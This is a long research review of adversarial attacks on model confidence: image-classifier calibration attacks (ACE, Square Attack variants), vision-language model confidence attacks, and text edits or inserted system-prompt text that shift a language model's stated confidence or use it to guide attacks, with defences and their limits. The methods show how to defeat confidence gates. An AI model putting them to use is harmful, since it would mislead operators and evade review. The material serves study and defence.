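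| Signal | AUROC on trivia | AUROC on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Hedging words relative to checking words | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Hedging and stated confidence combined | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Length of the response | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Hedging added nothing once the researchers took response length into account. Length helped only on mathematics, probably because harder problems need longer solutions. None of the signals from a single response was useful on both tasks.

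Agreement between repeated answers did better than the stated number because it reflects how the model's probability is spread over possible answers. The stated number is just more text, and this model writes something close to 99 after almost any answer. When the question is repeated, the same answer keeps coming back if the model has learned the fact; otherwise, several names or dates may be about equally likely, and the samples differ. Apple's interface doesn't reveal token probabilities, so a developer can see this spread only by sampling.

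Checking whether five sampled answers agree takes five times the computation of generating one, which on a phone drains the battery and makes the user wait. The check also withholds some correct answers. Pandey and colleagues chose an agreement threshold on separate questions and applied it to 103 new factual ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers rose from 43% (44 of 103) to 83% (24 of 29), but coverage fell to 28%. On 76 false-premise questions, confidently invented answers fell from 75% to about 3%. Some of that drop may come from a strict threshold, since the check also rejected most answers to ordinary questions.

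Comparing repeated samples can't expose an error that the model makes every time. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that may depend on a special meaning of a word, without giving it the definition. Disagreement among ten samples predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.62, no better than stated confidence. For common words with a new meaning, the AUROC fell to 0.56, perhaps because the model kept reading them in their everyday sense.

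### Confidence in the answer it gave

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters to see where the inflated numbers come from. They asked a factual question, let the model answer, and then asked for its confidence as a number from 0 to 99. Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate. The researchers measured the preference for high numbers as

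L = average logit over {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit over {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

They then edited the conversation so that the model seemed to have given a different answer, and measured L again. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, had wrongly answered "architect". The researchers tried four kinds of replacement on questions from the same trivia set:

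| Replacement | Example | Average change in L |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for the correct answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements, including the correct answer and "board game", lowered the preference for high confidence by about the same amount. If the number reflected a check against what the model knows, the correct answer should have kept that preference much higher than "board game" did. The model was confident in the answer it had committed to, whether or not that answer was true.

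This finding covers only some of the model's errors, because Zhao and colleagues analyzed confident errors for which substituting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. They excluded cases in which the correct answer raised confidence, and these involved different components of the model. Knowledge of the truth can therefore influence stated confidence on some questions. On the errors they studied, however, asking the model how sure it is does not independently check its answer. An attacker who finds such a question gets a wrong answer stated with high confidence.

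The researchers traced the effect to a small part of each network, mostly in its middle and later layers. They scored each connection by how much it contributed to L. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, out of more than 500,000, eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. Shifting the activity of just ten components reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on the trivia set from 49 points to 11. A standard recalibration formula, fitted to labelled answers, matched or beat this kind of intervention in most comparisons, so the intervention is mainly useful as evidence about the cause.

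Output probabilities may have a similar internal source. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They looked for attention heads (the units that carry information between words) that contributed to confident errors or did not contribute to confident correct answers. Switching off six to eight of these heads improved calibration with little loss of accuracy.

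### Whether a weak subject stays weak

An attacker who finds a subject on which a model is overconfident needs the overconfidence to last until there is something to gain from it. None of these studies tracks a subject from one version of a model to the next, so the evidence on whether overconfidence lasts is indirect.

Song and colleagues came closest to testing whether errors carry over between models. They gave the difficult questions found for one model to the others. The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.92 on the questions found for GPT-4o, but only 0.42 on those found for GPT-4o mini. The correlation between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which come from different companies, was 0.4 to 0.5. An attacker could therefore expect some errors to carry over, especially within a family of models, but the experiment didn't measure confidence.

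Chhikara's figures do include confidence. Questions about places had the lowest ECE, or tied for the lowest, in all six models. The highest ECE was on dates for three of the models, on numbers for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and on people for Gemma 2. An adversary who had learned to ask GPT-4o about numbers would have done slightly better on Llama 3 by asking about dates instead.

Further training can also change what a confidence score means. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared two code models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. In OpenCoder, average confidence on failing programs rose from 87% to 92%, with no clear change in how well confidence separated passing programs from failing ones. In DeepSeek-Coder, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Before tuning, failing programs tended to receive slightly higher confidence than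 passing ones, and tuning reversed this. Rathnasuriya and Yang advise developers to test confidence again after every update, but users may not know when an update has happened. Even Pandey and colleagues, who audited Apple's model, had no record of which build they had tested, and they warn that its behaviour may change.

An attacker doesn't need a region of overconfidence to persist if searching again is cheap. Two hundred questions are enough to check whether a known region is still there, and writing and answering them would cost less than a dollar at the prices Song and colleagues paid. Asking for a confidence score with each answer would add little to the cost, though measuring agreement among five samples would multiply the cost of answering by five. The larger risk to the attacker is that the developer updates the model between the check and the attack, particularly where a failed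 attempt could lead to a ban or an investigation.

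## Moving a classifier's confidence while its answer stays the same

An attacker who can edit inputs can raise or lower a model's confidence on an input they choose, so they do not need to find a subject on which the model is already overconfident. Researchers first learned to do this on image classifiers, because a digital photograph is a grid of numbers and a program can change every number slightly without a person noticing. Most attacks on these classifiers used such edits to change the answer, but calibration attacks change the confidence and keep the answer the same.

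### Reversing the ranking

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack on how a classifier's confidence ranks its answers. A confidence gate is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and the attack tries to reverse that order.

An image classifier computes a probability for every category, answers with the most probable one, and usually reports that probability as its confidence. The decision boundary consists of the images on which two categories tie for first, so images near it have low confidence, and an image that crosses it gets a different answer. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, ACE, moves correctly classified images towards the boundary and misclassified ones away from it, without letting any cross.

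For each photograph x, a program calculates the gradient of the confidence κ, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the confidence. It then changes every value by the same small amount ε:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the answer is right

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the answer is wrong

The program runs the classifier on the edited photograph. If the answer has changed, it halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the answer, it leaves the photograph unedited. The attack does some damage as soon as the classifier is more confident in one wrong answer than in a right one, whereas an attack that aims to change an answer either succeeds or fails.

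Galil and El-Yaniv tested an attack on five classifiers, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack changed the classifiers' confidence but not their answers, so the accuracy of one of them, EfficientNetB0, stayed at 77.7%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the answers kept when the least confident are discarded, rose from 6.9% to 55.3% on average across all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept). After the attack, almost all of the most confident fifth of its answers were wrong.

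This is about as bad as a ranking can get. If a share e of the answers are wrong, the worst ranking puts all of them at the top. Selective risk is then 100% until coverage reaches e, and e/c at any higher coverage c, which averages out at

e + e · ln(1/e)

For EfficientNetB0, e is 22.3% and the worst possible average is 55.8%, half a point above what the attack achieved.

The edits behind this result changed each pixel value by an average of about two thirds of one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Saving the picture might therefore undo some of the damage, because rounding erases any change smaller than half a step.

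Calculating the gradient also requires the classifier's parameters. To attack without them, Galil and El-Yaniv calculated the gradient on ten other networks and used only the target's answers. With edits averaging about seven steps, this version raised EfficientNetB0's average selective risk to 30.1%. The risk reached 45.7% for a target with the same design as the ten networks.

More elaborate confidence scores did not solve the problem. Galil and El-Yaniv averaged the probabilities of five networks, but an attacker with the parameters of all five still raised average selective risk from 6.4% to 52.3%. Larger groups of networks held up better against very small edits. At a tenth of the edit size, average risk reached 27% for a single network and 13% for a group of ten. Averaging 30 runs of one network, with random parts switched off in each, gave little protection. SelectiveNet, which has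 a separate output for rejecting doubtful images, was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the error rate among its accepted answers rose from 0.12% to about 8%.

The attacker has to know which answers are wrong, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. Another accurate model could supply a good guess. Some attackers already know, such as a person who files a false claim and knows that "valid" is the wrong answer.

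### An example with unchanged accuracy

Suppose an insurer's classifier judges 1,000 photographs of storm damage and reports either 95% or 65% confidence for each. It is correct on 665 of the 700 photographs it rates at 95% and 195 of the 300 it rates at 65%, so it is perfectly calibrated. A gate accepts every answer with at least 90% confidence.

An attacker edits 200 of the photographs without changing any of the classifier's answers. The edits raise the classifier's confidence in 100 wrong answers from 65% to 95% and lower its confidence in 100 right answers from 95% to 65%.

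| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% |
| Average confidence | 86% | 86% |
| Coverage | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 points | 20 points |
| Selective risk | 5% (35 of 700) | 19.3% (135 of 700) |

After the attack, the classifier is right about 565 of the 700 photographs at 95% confidence, an accuracy of 80.7% and a gap of 14.3 points. It is right about 295 of the 300 at 65% confidence, an accuracy of 98.3% and a gap of 33.3 points. The ECE is therefore 0.7 × 14.3 + 0.3 × 33.3 = 20 points.

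A monitor that tracks accuracy counts 860 right answers both times and raises no alarm. Monitoring the scores doesn't help either, because 100 of them moved in each direction. The clerks who handle referrals would find that 98% of the answers sent to them were right, up from 65%. The insurer could reasonably conclude that its gate was too strict and lower the threshold, which would make things worse. To notice the attack, someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers.

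A group of dishonest claimants controls only its own photographs, so it could carry out only half of this attack. If the edits raised the classifier's confidence in the 100 wrong answers without changing it for the right ones, coverage would rise from 70% to 80% and selective risk would rise to 16.9%. The insurer might notice the extra acceptances, but 100 would be hard to spot among 100,000 claims.

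### Four attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, distinguished four goals that such an attacker might have:

- An underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the top category over the runner-up.
- An overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the top category towards 100%.
- A maximum miscalibration attack applies the underconfidence attack to right answers and the overconfidence attack to wrong ones, as ACE does.
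- A random confidence attack picks a target for each image at random and moves the confidence towards it, so that the scores look plausible but mean very little.

All four attacks must leave the classifier's answer unchanged, and in the main experiments they could change each pixel value by at most about 13 on a scale of 0 to 255. Only the maximum miscalibration attack requires the attacker to know which answers are right.

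Obadinma and colleagues adapted a method called Square Attack, which needs the classifier's probabilities but not its parameters. The attack changes a square patch at a random position in the image, queries the classifier, and keeps the change if the confidence moved in the intended direction and the answer stayed the same. It repeats this up to 1,000 times per image. They tested it on ResNet-50, a standard image network, and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which uses the same kind of architecture as language models. Each model classified 500 test images from each of three collections: CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, which show everyday objects, and a set of German traffic signs.

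The researchers measured the damage with ECE and with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error, which needs no bins. To calculate KS, a program goes through the answers in order of confidence, keeps a running total of confidence minus correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), and divides the furthest that the total gets from zero by the number of answers. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was 88.1% throughout:

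| Attack | Median queries per image | Average confidence | ECE (points) | KS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.6% | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Underconfidence | 43 | 46.5% | 54.0 | 47.9 |
| Overconfidence | 1 | 99.6% | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 42 | 50.2% | 60.6 | 49.7 |
| Random confidence | 43 | 51.4% | 55.8 | 46.1 |

Under the maximum miscalibration attack, KS is lower than ECE because underconfident and overconfident answers offset each other in its running total. The overconfidence attack used a median of one query, probably because the search stops once confidence is above 99% and many images started there.

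Maximum miscalibration did similar damage to the other combinations of model and dataset, although Caltech-101 took more queries:

| Model and images | Accuracy | Median queries | ECE before and after | KS before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 287 | 3.5 → 39.7 | 3.1 → 37.9 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 97.2% | 102 | 1.9 → 41.9 | 0.8 → 40.2 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 63 | 6.4 → 61.6 | 5.4 → 56.4 |
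| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 270 | 13.7 → 41.5 | 13.6 → 41.4 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 88 | 4.0 → 51.9 | 2.6 → 48.0 |

In theory, the attack could go much further. With accuracy q and K categories, the worst case puts every wrong answer at 100% confidence and every right answer at 1/K, the lowest confidence the top category can have. The wrong answers then contribute 1 − q to the ECE and the right ones q(1 − 1/K), for a total of 1 − q/K, or about 99 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limit on the number of rounds. Their stopping rule probably contributed too, because the search on a right answer ends once the top two categories are within one point of each other, when each can still have a probability of nearly 50%.

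The overconfidence attack shows a flaw in using ECE to measure harm. The attack lowered ECE in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, because the classifiers had been slightly underconfident. An operator who tracked only ECE would have recorded an improvement, even though a gate would have accepted any wrong answer whose confidence the attack raised above the threshold.

Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. For traffic signs that ResNet-50 had classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the score by ten points took an average of 12 queries, and raising it by ten took about 100. It is therefore easier to flood the clerks with referrals than to get an error accepted, but an attacker can still send a hundred queries with little effort unless the operator limits or watches them.

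### Defences and what remained after them

Obadinma and colleagues first checked whether existing detectors could recognise the edited images. On CIFAR-100, a detector called SpectralDefense was 98% accurate against the ordinary, answer-changing version of Square Attack. Its accuracy was 65.5% against the underconfidence version and 50.5% against the overconfidence version, while guessing would give 50%. But when the attacker used the classifier's parameters on traffic signs, the same detector was at least 93% accurate against every version they tried.

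They then ran the maximum miscalibration attack against recalibration methods and defences. Temperature scaling, the most common form of recalibration, divides the network's raw scores by a constant fitted on ordinary data. Spline calibration fits a flexible curve to the relation between confidence and accuracy. Adversarial training adds answer-changing edits to the training data, while the researchers' own variant, CAAT, trains on images edited by calibration attacks. A defence called AAA adjusts the scores that the classifier returns, in order to mislead an attacker who searches by querying. The researchers' other proposal, compression scaling, moves low confidence scores into a narrower and higher range. The ECE of ResNet-50 after the attack was as follows, in points:

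| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Spline calibration | 68.1 | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| Adversarial training | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| CAAT | 50.4 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| AAA | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, because operators fit it to unedited images. CAAT left a larger calibration error than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, though it lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-100, to 84% instead of 79%. Three networks from a public leaderboard of robust models had ECEs of 14–19 points before the attack and 21–25 points after it. Their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 62–69%.

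Compression scaling has the best overall results, but I doubt that it would protect a gate. These classifiers are right most of the time, so raising low scores brings average confidence closer to accuracy and reduces the ECE. But if higher scores always map to higher values, the order of the answers doesn't change. Wrong answers that the attack has lifted above right ones stay above them, and a gate that accepts the top 70% of answers accepts the same ones as before. AAA works by misleading people who query the classifier, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the parameters and can calculate edits without querying it. Some researchers have instead tried to prove limits on how far any small edit can move confidence.

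### Models that answer questions about pictures

These classifiers pick one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model writes a text answer to a question about a picture, so an attacker has to preserve a whole sequence of tokens. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that confidence can still change while the answer stays exactly the same.

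The researchers tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions about pictures. For each of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they assembled 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attack uses the model's parameters to calculate edits to the picture, changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and leaves the question unchanged. During the search for edits, every token of the answer must keep a clear lead over the next most likely token. Afterwards, the researchers generated the answer again from the edited picture and discarded the item if any character had changed, which left 11,959 of the 12,000 items.

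The attack targeted seven confidence scores. One was the probability of the answer's tokens. The others used the model's internal activity, for example by training a small program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether the answer was right. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the combination. After it, the median was 0.09 or lower in every combination, so wrong answers almost always had higher confidence than right ones.

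An attacker who didn't know which answers were right could use the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering high scores and raising low ones. In tests on two confidence scores, this reduced the median AUROC to between 0.29 and 0.44. Such an attacker can't expect to bring the AUROC close to zero, because even completely reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80 only lowers it to 0.20.

Of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score, 83 ended below 0.5. To explain the exception, Khanmohammadi and colleagues split the AUROC into two parts:

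AUROC = w · A_same + (1 − w) · A_cross

The AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. Here w is the share of these pairs whose answers have the same wording, such as "yes" to questions about two different pictures. A_same is the AUROC on those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC on the rest. For the exception, a score on the model Molmo2-4B, the sum is 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467 = 0.520. On identically worded answers, the attack has to push the right answer's score below the wrong one's. The ranges over which it could move the two scores overlapped in only 36% of pairs for Molmo2-4B, compared with 99.8% for another model on the same question set. But 0.520 was within the margin of error of 0.5, so even this score was close to useless.

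Even when the answer stays fixed, the probabilities of other tokens can change, and the attack might have worked entirely through those changes. The researchers therefore repeated it while limiting how far the model's full set of token probabilities could shift. For one of the probes, an average of 62% of the effect remained, so much of the change in that probe's confidence did not depend on large changes in what the model was likely to write.

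They also attacked a gate that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, which they set so that 10% of wrong answers passed on unedited pictures. In the worst case, the gate accepted 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. For one model, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%, on a set where accepting everything would have given 50%. Real questions produce fewer errors than this balanced set, so the researchers reweighted the results to match each model's usual error rate. After reweighting, attacks aimed at the gate itself left the accepted answers less accurate than the full set of answers in all 12 combinations.

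Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative on clean pictures. On one combination, a lightly hardened probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean pictures and 0.061 on attacked ones. The most resistant version the researchers could train raised the AUROC on attacked pictures to 0.385 but lowered it to 0.629 on clean ones. They did not try retraining the underlying models.

Asking a second model to check the answer helped only when the attacker had no access to that model. The checker's average AUROC was 0.66 on clean pictures and 0.57 on pictures edited to fool the first model. The AUROC fell to 0.48 when the attacker could query the checker's score, and to 0.29 when the attacker had its parameters.

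The attack was also less reliable on long answers. When answers ran to dozens of tokens, the token-probability score still failed on all four models, but two widely used kinds of probe kept an AUROC of about 0.6 on two of the models. The researchers couldn't explain why the attack worked less well on those two.

For the main attack, the attacker needs the answering model's parameters and control over the picture, which mostly limits the attack to models whose developers publish the parameters. Each picture also needs a separate calculation, and the edits did not carry over well to other models. Heavy JPEG compression removed between a quarter and two thirds of the range over which the attacker could move the confidence. The main results do not cover stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers, two scores that users of closed models often have to rely on.

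## Attacks on the confidence that language models state

Customers of a closed language model often act on the confidence it states, and an attacker who uses the same service can read the same number. The attacker may target that number directly, since edits to the input can change it. The attacker can also use it to guide an attack, by checking it after each edit to see whether the edit helped.

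### Lowering the number

A year after publishing the four attacks on classifiers with a colleague, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) targeted stated confidence in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker has no access to parameters or token probabilities, but can send text, read the reply and try again. The attacker can edit the user's question, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every question), or a worked example that shows the model how to answer. The attacker tries to lower the stated confidence while keeping the meaning of the text close to the original.

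The main tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with a smaller check on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. For each test, the researchers drew 200 questions from one of three sets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). They asked for confidence in four ways:

- The model gives a letter and a percentage straight away.
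- It reasons step by step first, then gives both.
- It states a confidence for each step of its reasoning, then one for the final answer.
- It answers several times with step-by-step reasoning, and a program takes the most common answer and the average confidence.

Two of the text attacks measure how much the confidence changes when each word is left out, then replace the most influential words with synonyms. One of these also uses typing errors. The other two repeatedly try random changes, either typing errors or word edits (synonyms, deletions and swaps of neighbouring words). The averages below cover both smaller models unless the row names another.

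| Text edited, and how | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions on which it fell | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, chosen synonyms | 5.8 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Question, random word edits | 7.6 | 42.5% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| System prompt, random word edits | 11.2 | 43.0% | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Worked example, random word edits | 9.0 | 43.3% | 54.6% | 80.2% |
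| Question, random word edits, Llama-3-70B | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Question, random word edits, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |

When an edit to the question lowered the smaller models' confidence, the average drop was about 18 points. A drop that size would take an answer from 90% to 72%, which is below many thresholds. Confidence was easiest to lower when it was already low. On medical questions, random word edits lowered GPT-3.5's direct confidence only from 93.7% to 92.3%, but when the model rated each step, the same kind of edit lowered its confidence from 63.6% to 52.9%.

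Obadinma and Zhu found that stated confidence hardly moved under attacks that weren't designed to change it. They deleted words from questions one after another, starting with the most influential. Even with most of the question gone, average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value, while more and more answers changed. They also tried film reviews that other researchers had edited to fool classifiers. These edits reduced the models' accuracy but lowered their confidence by 5% at most. An attack designed only to change answers can therefore produce confident errors.

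### When the answer changes too

A calibration attack changes a model's confidence without changing its answer, but these attacks often changed the answer too. When that happens, the new confidence refers to a different claim, so a fall in confidence is hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with 90% confidence in each, and an attacker's edits make 40 of the answers wrong and lower the confidence in those 40 to 70%. Average confidence falls by 8 points, to 82%, but accuracy falls by 40 points, to 60%, so a model that was underconfident by 10 points becomes overconfident by 22.

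Changing a model's answer can also correct it. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so changing a wrong answer should make it right. Random word edits changed 29.5% of the correct answers that GPT-3.5 gave with step-by-step reasoning, and 85.2% of the wrong ones. If the model's accuracy was 73% before the edits, which fits the published rates, it would have been about 74% afterward.

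The highest rate in the paper, 100% of correct answers changed, calls for even more caution. One of the results behind it comes from Llama-3-8B reasoning step by step on TruthfulQA. The published percentages fit only a score of 7 correct answers out of 200 before the attack, whereas they imply 126 when the same model answered directly. The step-by-step score is far worse than guessing, so the software may have misread many of those answers. For GPT-3.5, where the implied scores look normal, random word edits changed an average of 28% of correct answers.

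Obadinma and Zhu report some evidence that attacks can shift a model's stated confidence without changing its answer. Confidence shifted most on questions where the answer also changed. But when they ran versions of the attacks that targeted only confidence, the size of the shift did not depend strongly on whether the answer changed.

All these attacks try to lower confidence. The researchers expect that attackers could also raise it, but by less, because the models already state high numbers. In a system that accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, the changed answers are more dangerous than the lower scores, because the system can accept a wrong answer if the model states it with the same confidence as before.

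### Text that lowers confidence on every question

Another version of the attack adds a fixed piece of text to the system prompt to lower the model's stated confidence on any question that follows. The attacker finds this text in advance by searching, using only the confidence stated in the model's replies. The attacker also needs a way to alter the system prompt. Honest users then get distorted confidence scores on ordinary questions.

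Obadinma and Zhu compared two versions of this text, one of them made to sound natural, with a control that added random words related to confidence:

| Added text | Llama-3-8B: fall in confidence (points) | Llama-3-8B: correct answers changed | GPT-3.5: fall in confidence (points) | GPT-3.5: correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Words found by search | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
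| Natural-sounding text found by search | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

The random words barely changed average confidence, so most of the fall came from the search. The search accounts for a much smaller share of the changed answers, because random words alone changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers. The largest average fall in confidence was 29.5 points, in a test where Llama-3-8B reasoned step by step. The published rates imply that the model had answered only 11 of that test's 200 questions correctly, so this figure, like the 100%, is based on very few questions.

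An attacker may not need to run a search. Obadinma and Zhu also added phrases that asked the models to change how confident they were, and these caused very large shifts in their confidence.

### Defences that also changed ordinary scores

Obadinma and Zhu tested several existing defences against the natural-sounding text on Llama-3-8B. One paraphrases the prompt. Another, SmoothLLM, makes random changes to copies of the prompt and combines the replies. They also tested two filters. LLM-Guard screens prompts, and the other filter rejects text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

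A good defence would bring confidence on attacked prompts back to its level on clean ones. Without a defence, the added text lowered confidence by about 4 points on average across the three ways of asking tested. Paraphrasing the prompts as a defence widened this gap to about 9 points. On medical questions that the model answered directly, paraphrasing lowered average confidence by half a point on clean prompts and by 34.5 points on attacked ones. SmoothLLM narrowed the average gap to about 2 points, but in every test it changed the stated confidence on more than 70% of clean questions.

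Obadinma and Zhu explain that these two defences themselves disturb confidence, because they alter every prompt, attacked or not. An operator who had fitted a threshold on unaltered prompts would have to refit it. In most cases, the filters missed most of the attacked prompts. The researchers chose natural-sounding text because it is harder to filter, so a filter might do better against a list of unrelated words.

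### Following the number to a wrong answer

Stated confidence can also help an attacker whose goal is a wrong answer. If a reply includes a confidence score, the attacker can see when an unsuccessful edit has brought the model closer to changing its answer. If the reply contains only the answer, the attacker cannot see any progress until an edit succeeds.

Suppose an attacker can replace any of five words, each with one of ten synonyms, and only one pair of replacements changes the answer. There are ten pairs of words and 100 combinations for each, so an attacker who sees only the answer has to search 1,000 combinations, which takes about 500 attempts on average. If the attacker also sees the model's stated confidence, and it drops a little whenever either of the right replacements is in place, they can test replacements one at a time and find both in at most 50 attempts.

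Earlier attacks on systems that reveal only answers avoid such a blind search by first altering the text so heavily that the answer is wrong. They then undo changes while checking that the answer stays wrong, much as Bennette and colleagues did with photographs. Each check requires a query.

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, built an attack that starts from the original text. It asks the model for several guesses, up to 20, and then for its confidence in each guess, in one of five words from "Lowest" (one point) to "Highest" (five points). A program adds up the points for each possible answer and, apart from some small constants, divides each sum by the total. If the model guesses "positive" four times with high confidence (four points each) and "negative" twice with low confidence (two points each), "positive" gets 16 of the 20 points, or 80%.

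The attack then chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a replacement that lowers the score of the current answer, and stops when the answer changes or it runs out of words. An automatic measure of similarity is used to reject edits that change the meaning too much. In one example, a single replacement in a positive film review raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. The answer was still "positive", so an attacker without the score would have seen no progress. A second replacement raised the score to 0.78 and changed the answer.

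Formento and colleagues tested the attack on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using film reviews, news topics and StrategyQA. The table compares it with two earlier methods that use only the model's answer. Each cell gives the figures for the new attack, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, in that order. The last column gives the average number of queries per attempt divided by the success rate, so it includes queries from failed attempts.

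| Model and task | Success rate (%) | Queries in a successful attack | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 19.7 / 9.7 / 8.4 | 26 / 83 / 171 | 111 / 114 / 296 |
| Llama-3-8B, news | 30.7 / 26.7 / 19.4 | 42 / 153 / 100 | 139 / 163 / 125 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 45.7 / 29.7 / 24.7 | 11 / 20 / 52 | 19 / 27 / 78 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | 17.9 / 14.1 / 16.1 | 25 / 73 / 184 | 130 / 94 / 242 |
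| Mistral-7B, news | 38.3 / 20.0 / 26.4 | 43 / 159 / 77 | 112 / 174 / 91 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 39.3 / 31.0 / 26.2 | 11 / 21 / 46 | 22 / 28 / 64 |

The new attack had the highest success rate in all six tests, and its successful attacks used the fewest queries. A fourth method, which does no optimisation, succeeded less than 4% of the time. When failed attacks are also counted, the new attack used the fewest queries in only three of the six tests, because the earlier methods made few queries on texts where they failed. TextHoaxer also finished sooner in every test. On the news articles with Llama-3-8B, it took four and a half hours, compared with more than 24 for the new attack. The graded signal mainly helped the new attack find wrong answers that the other methods missed.

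Formento and colleagues' score combines many guesses, so it also falls when some of the guesses switch to another answer. Some of its usefulness may come from this disagreement rather than from the confidence words. This could explain why their results seem to conflict with Obadinma and Zhu's finding that stated confidence hardly responds to damaged questions.

### Who benefits from a better score

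Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) that a better calibrated score can help attackers as well as honest users. They trained three Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice questions and flag unsafe text. They used the token probability of the final decision as the model's confidence. Before training, about 95% or more of sampled decisions had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct decisions improved accuracy but left the models extremely overconfident. A revised training method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 9 points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, and produced a wider spread of confidence scores.

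A wider spread of confidence scores is more useful to users because it separates doubtful decisions from safe ones. Yaldiz and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker could use the same information to find inputs on which the model is close to changing its decision. Formento and colleagues show that an attacker can use stated confidence in this way, but not that better calibration makes the attack more effective. They expect that it does, but their six tests can't settle the question because the tasks also differed in difficulty.

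An attacker can use a miscalibrated confidence score as long as it usually falls as the model gets closer to changing its answer. If a model's stated confidence were always 20 points above its true chance of being correct, it would mislead honest users but guide an attacker as well as a calibrated score would. If the stated confidence is 99% for every answer, an attacker can't use it to guide the attack, but every wrong answer passes a filter that accepts answers at that confidence.

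Yaldiz and colleagues suggest keeping the score internal, for example to decide when a person should review an answer, though they say this would not remove the problem entirely. The results above give a rough idea of the possible benefit. If hiding the score forced attackers back to the best earlier method, their success rate would fall from 46% to 30% against Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA, but only from 18% to 16% against Mistral-7B on film reviews.

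Hiding the confidence score may help even less than this suggests, because an attacker can recover some of the hidden information. An attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. A claimant can see whether the insurer paid at once or sent the claim to a clerk, which shows whether the score was above the threshold. In a chat service, the attacker can ask the model how sure it is.

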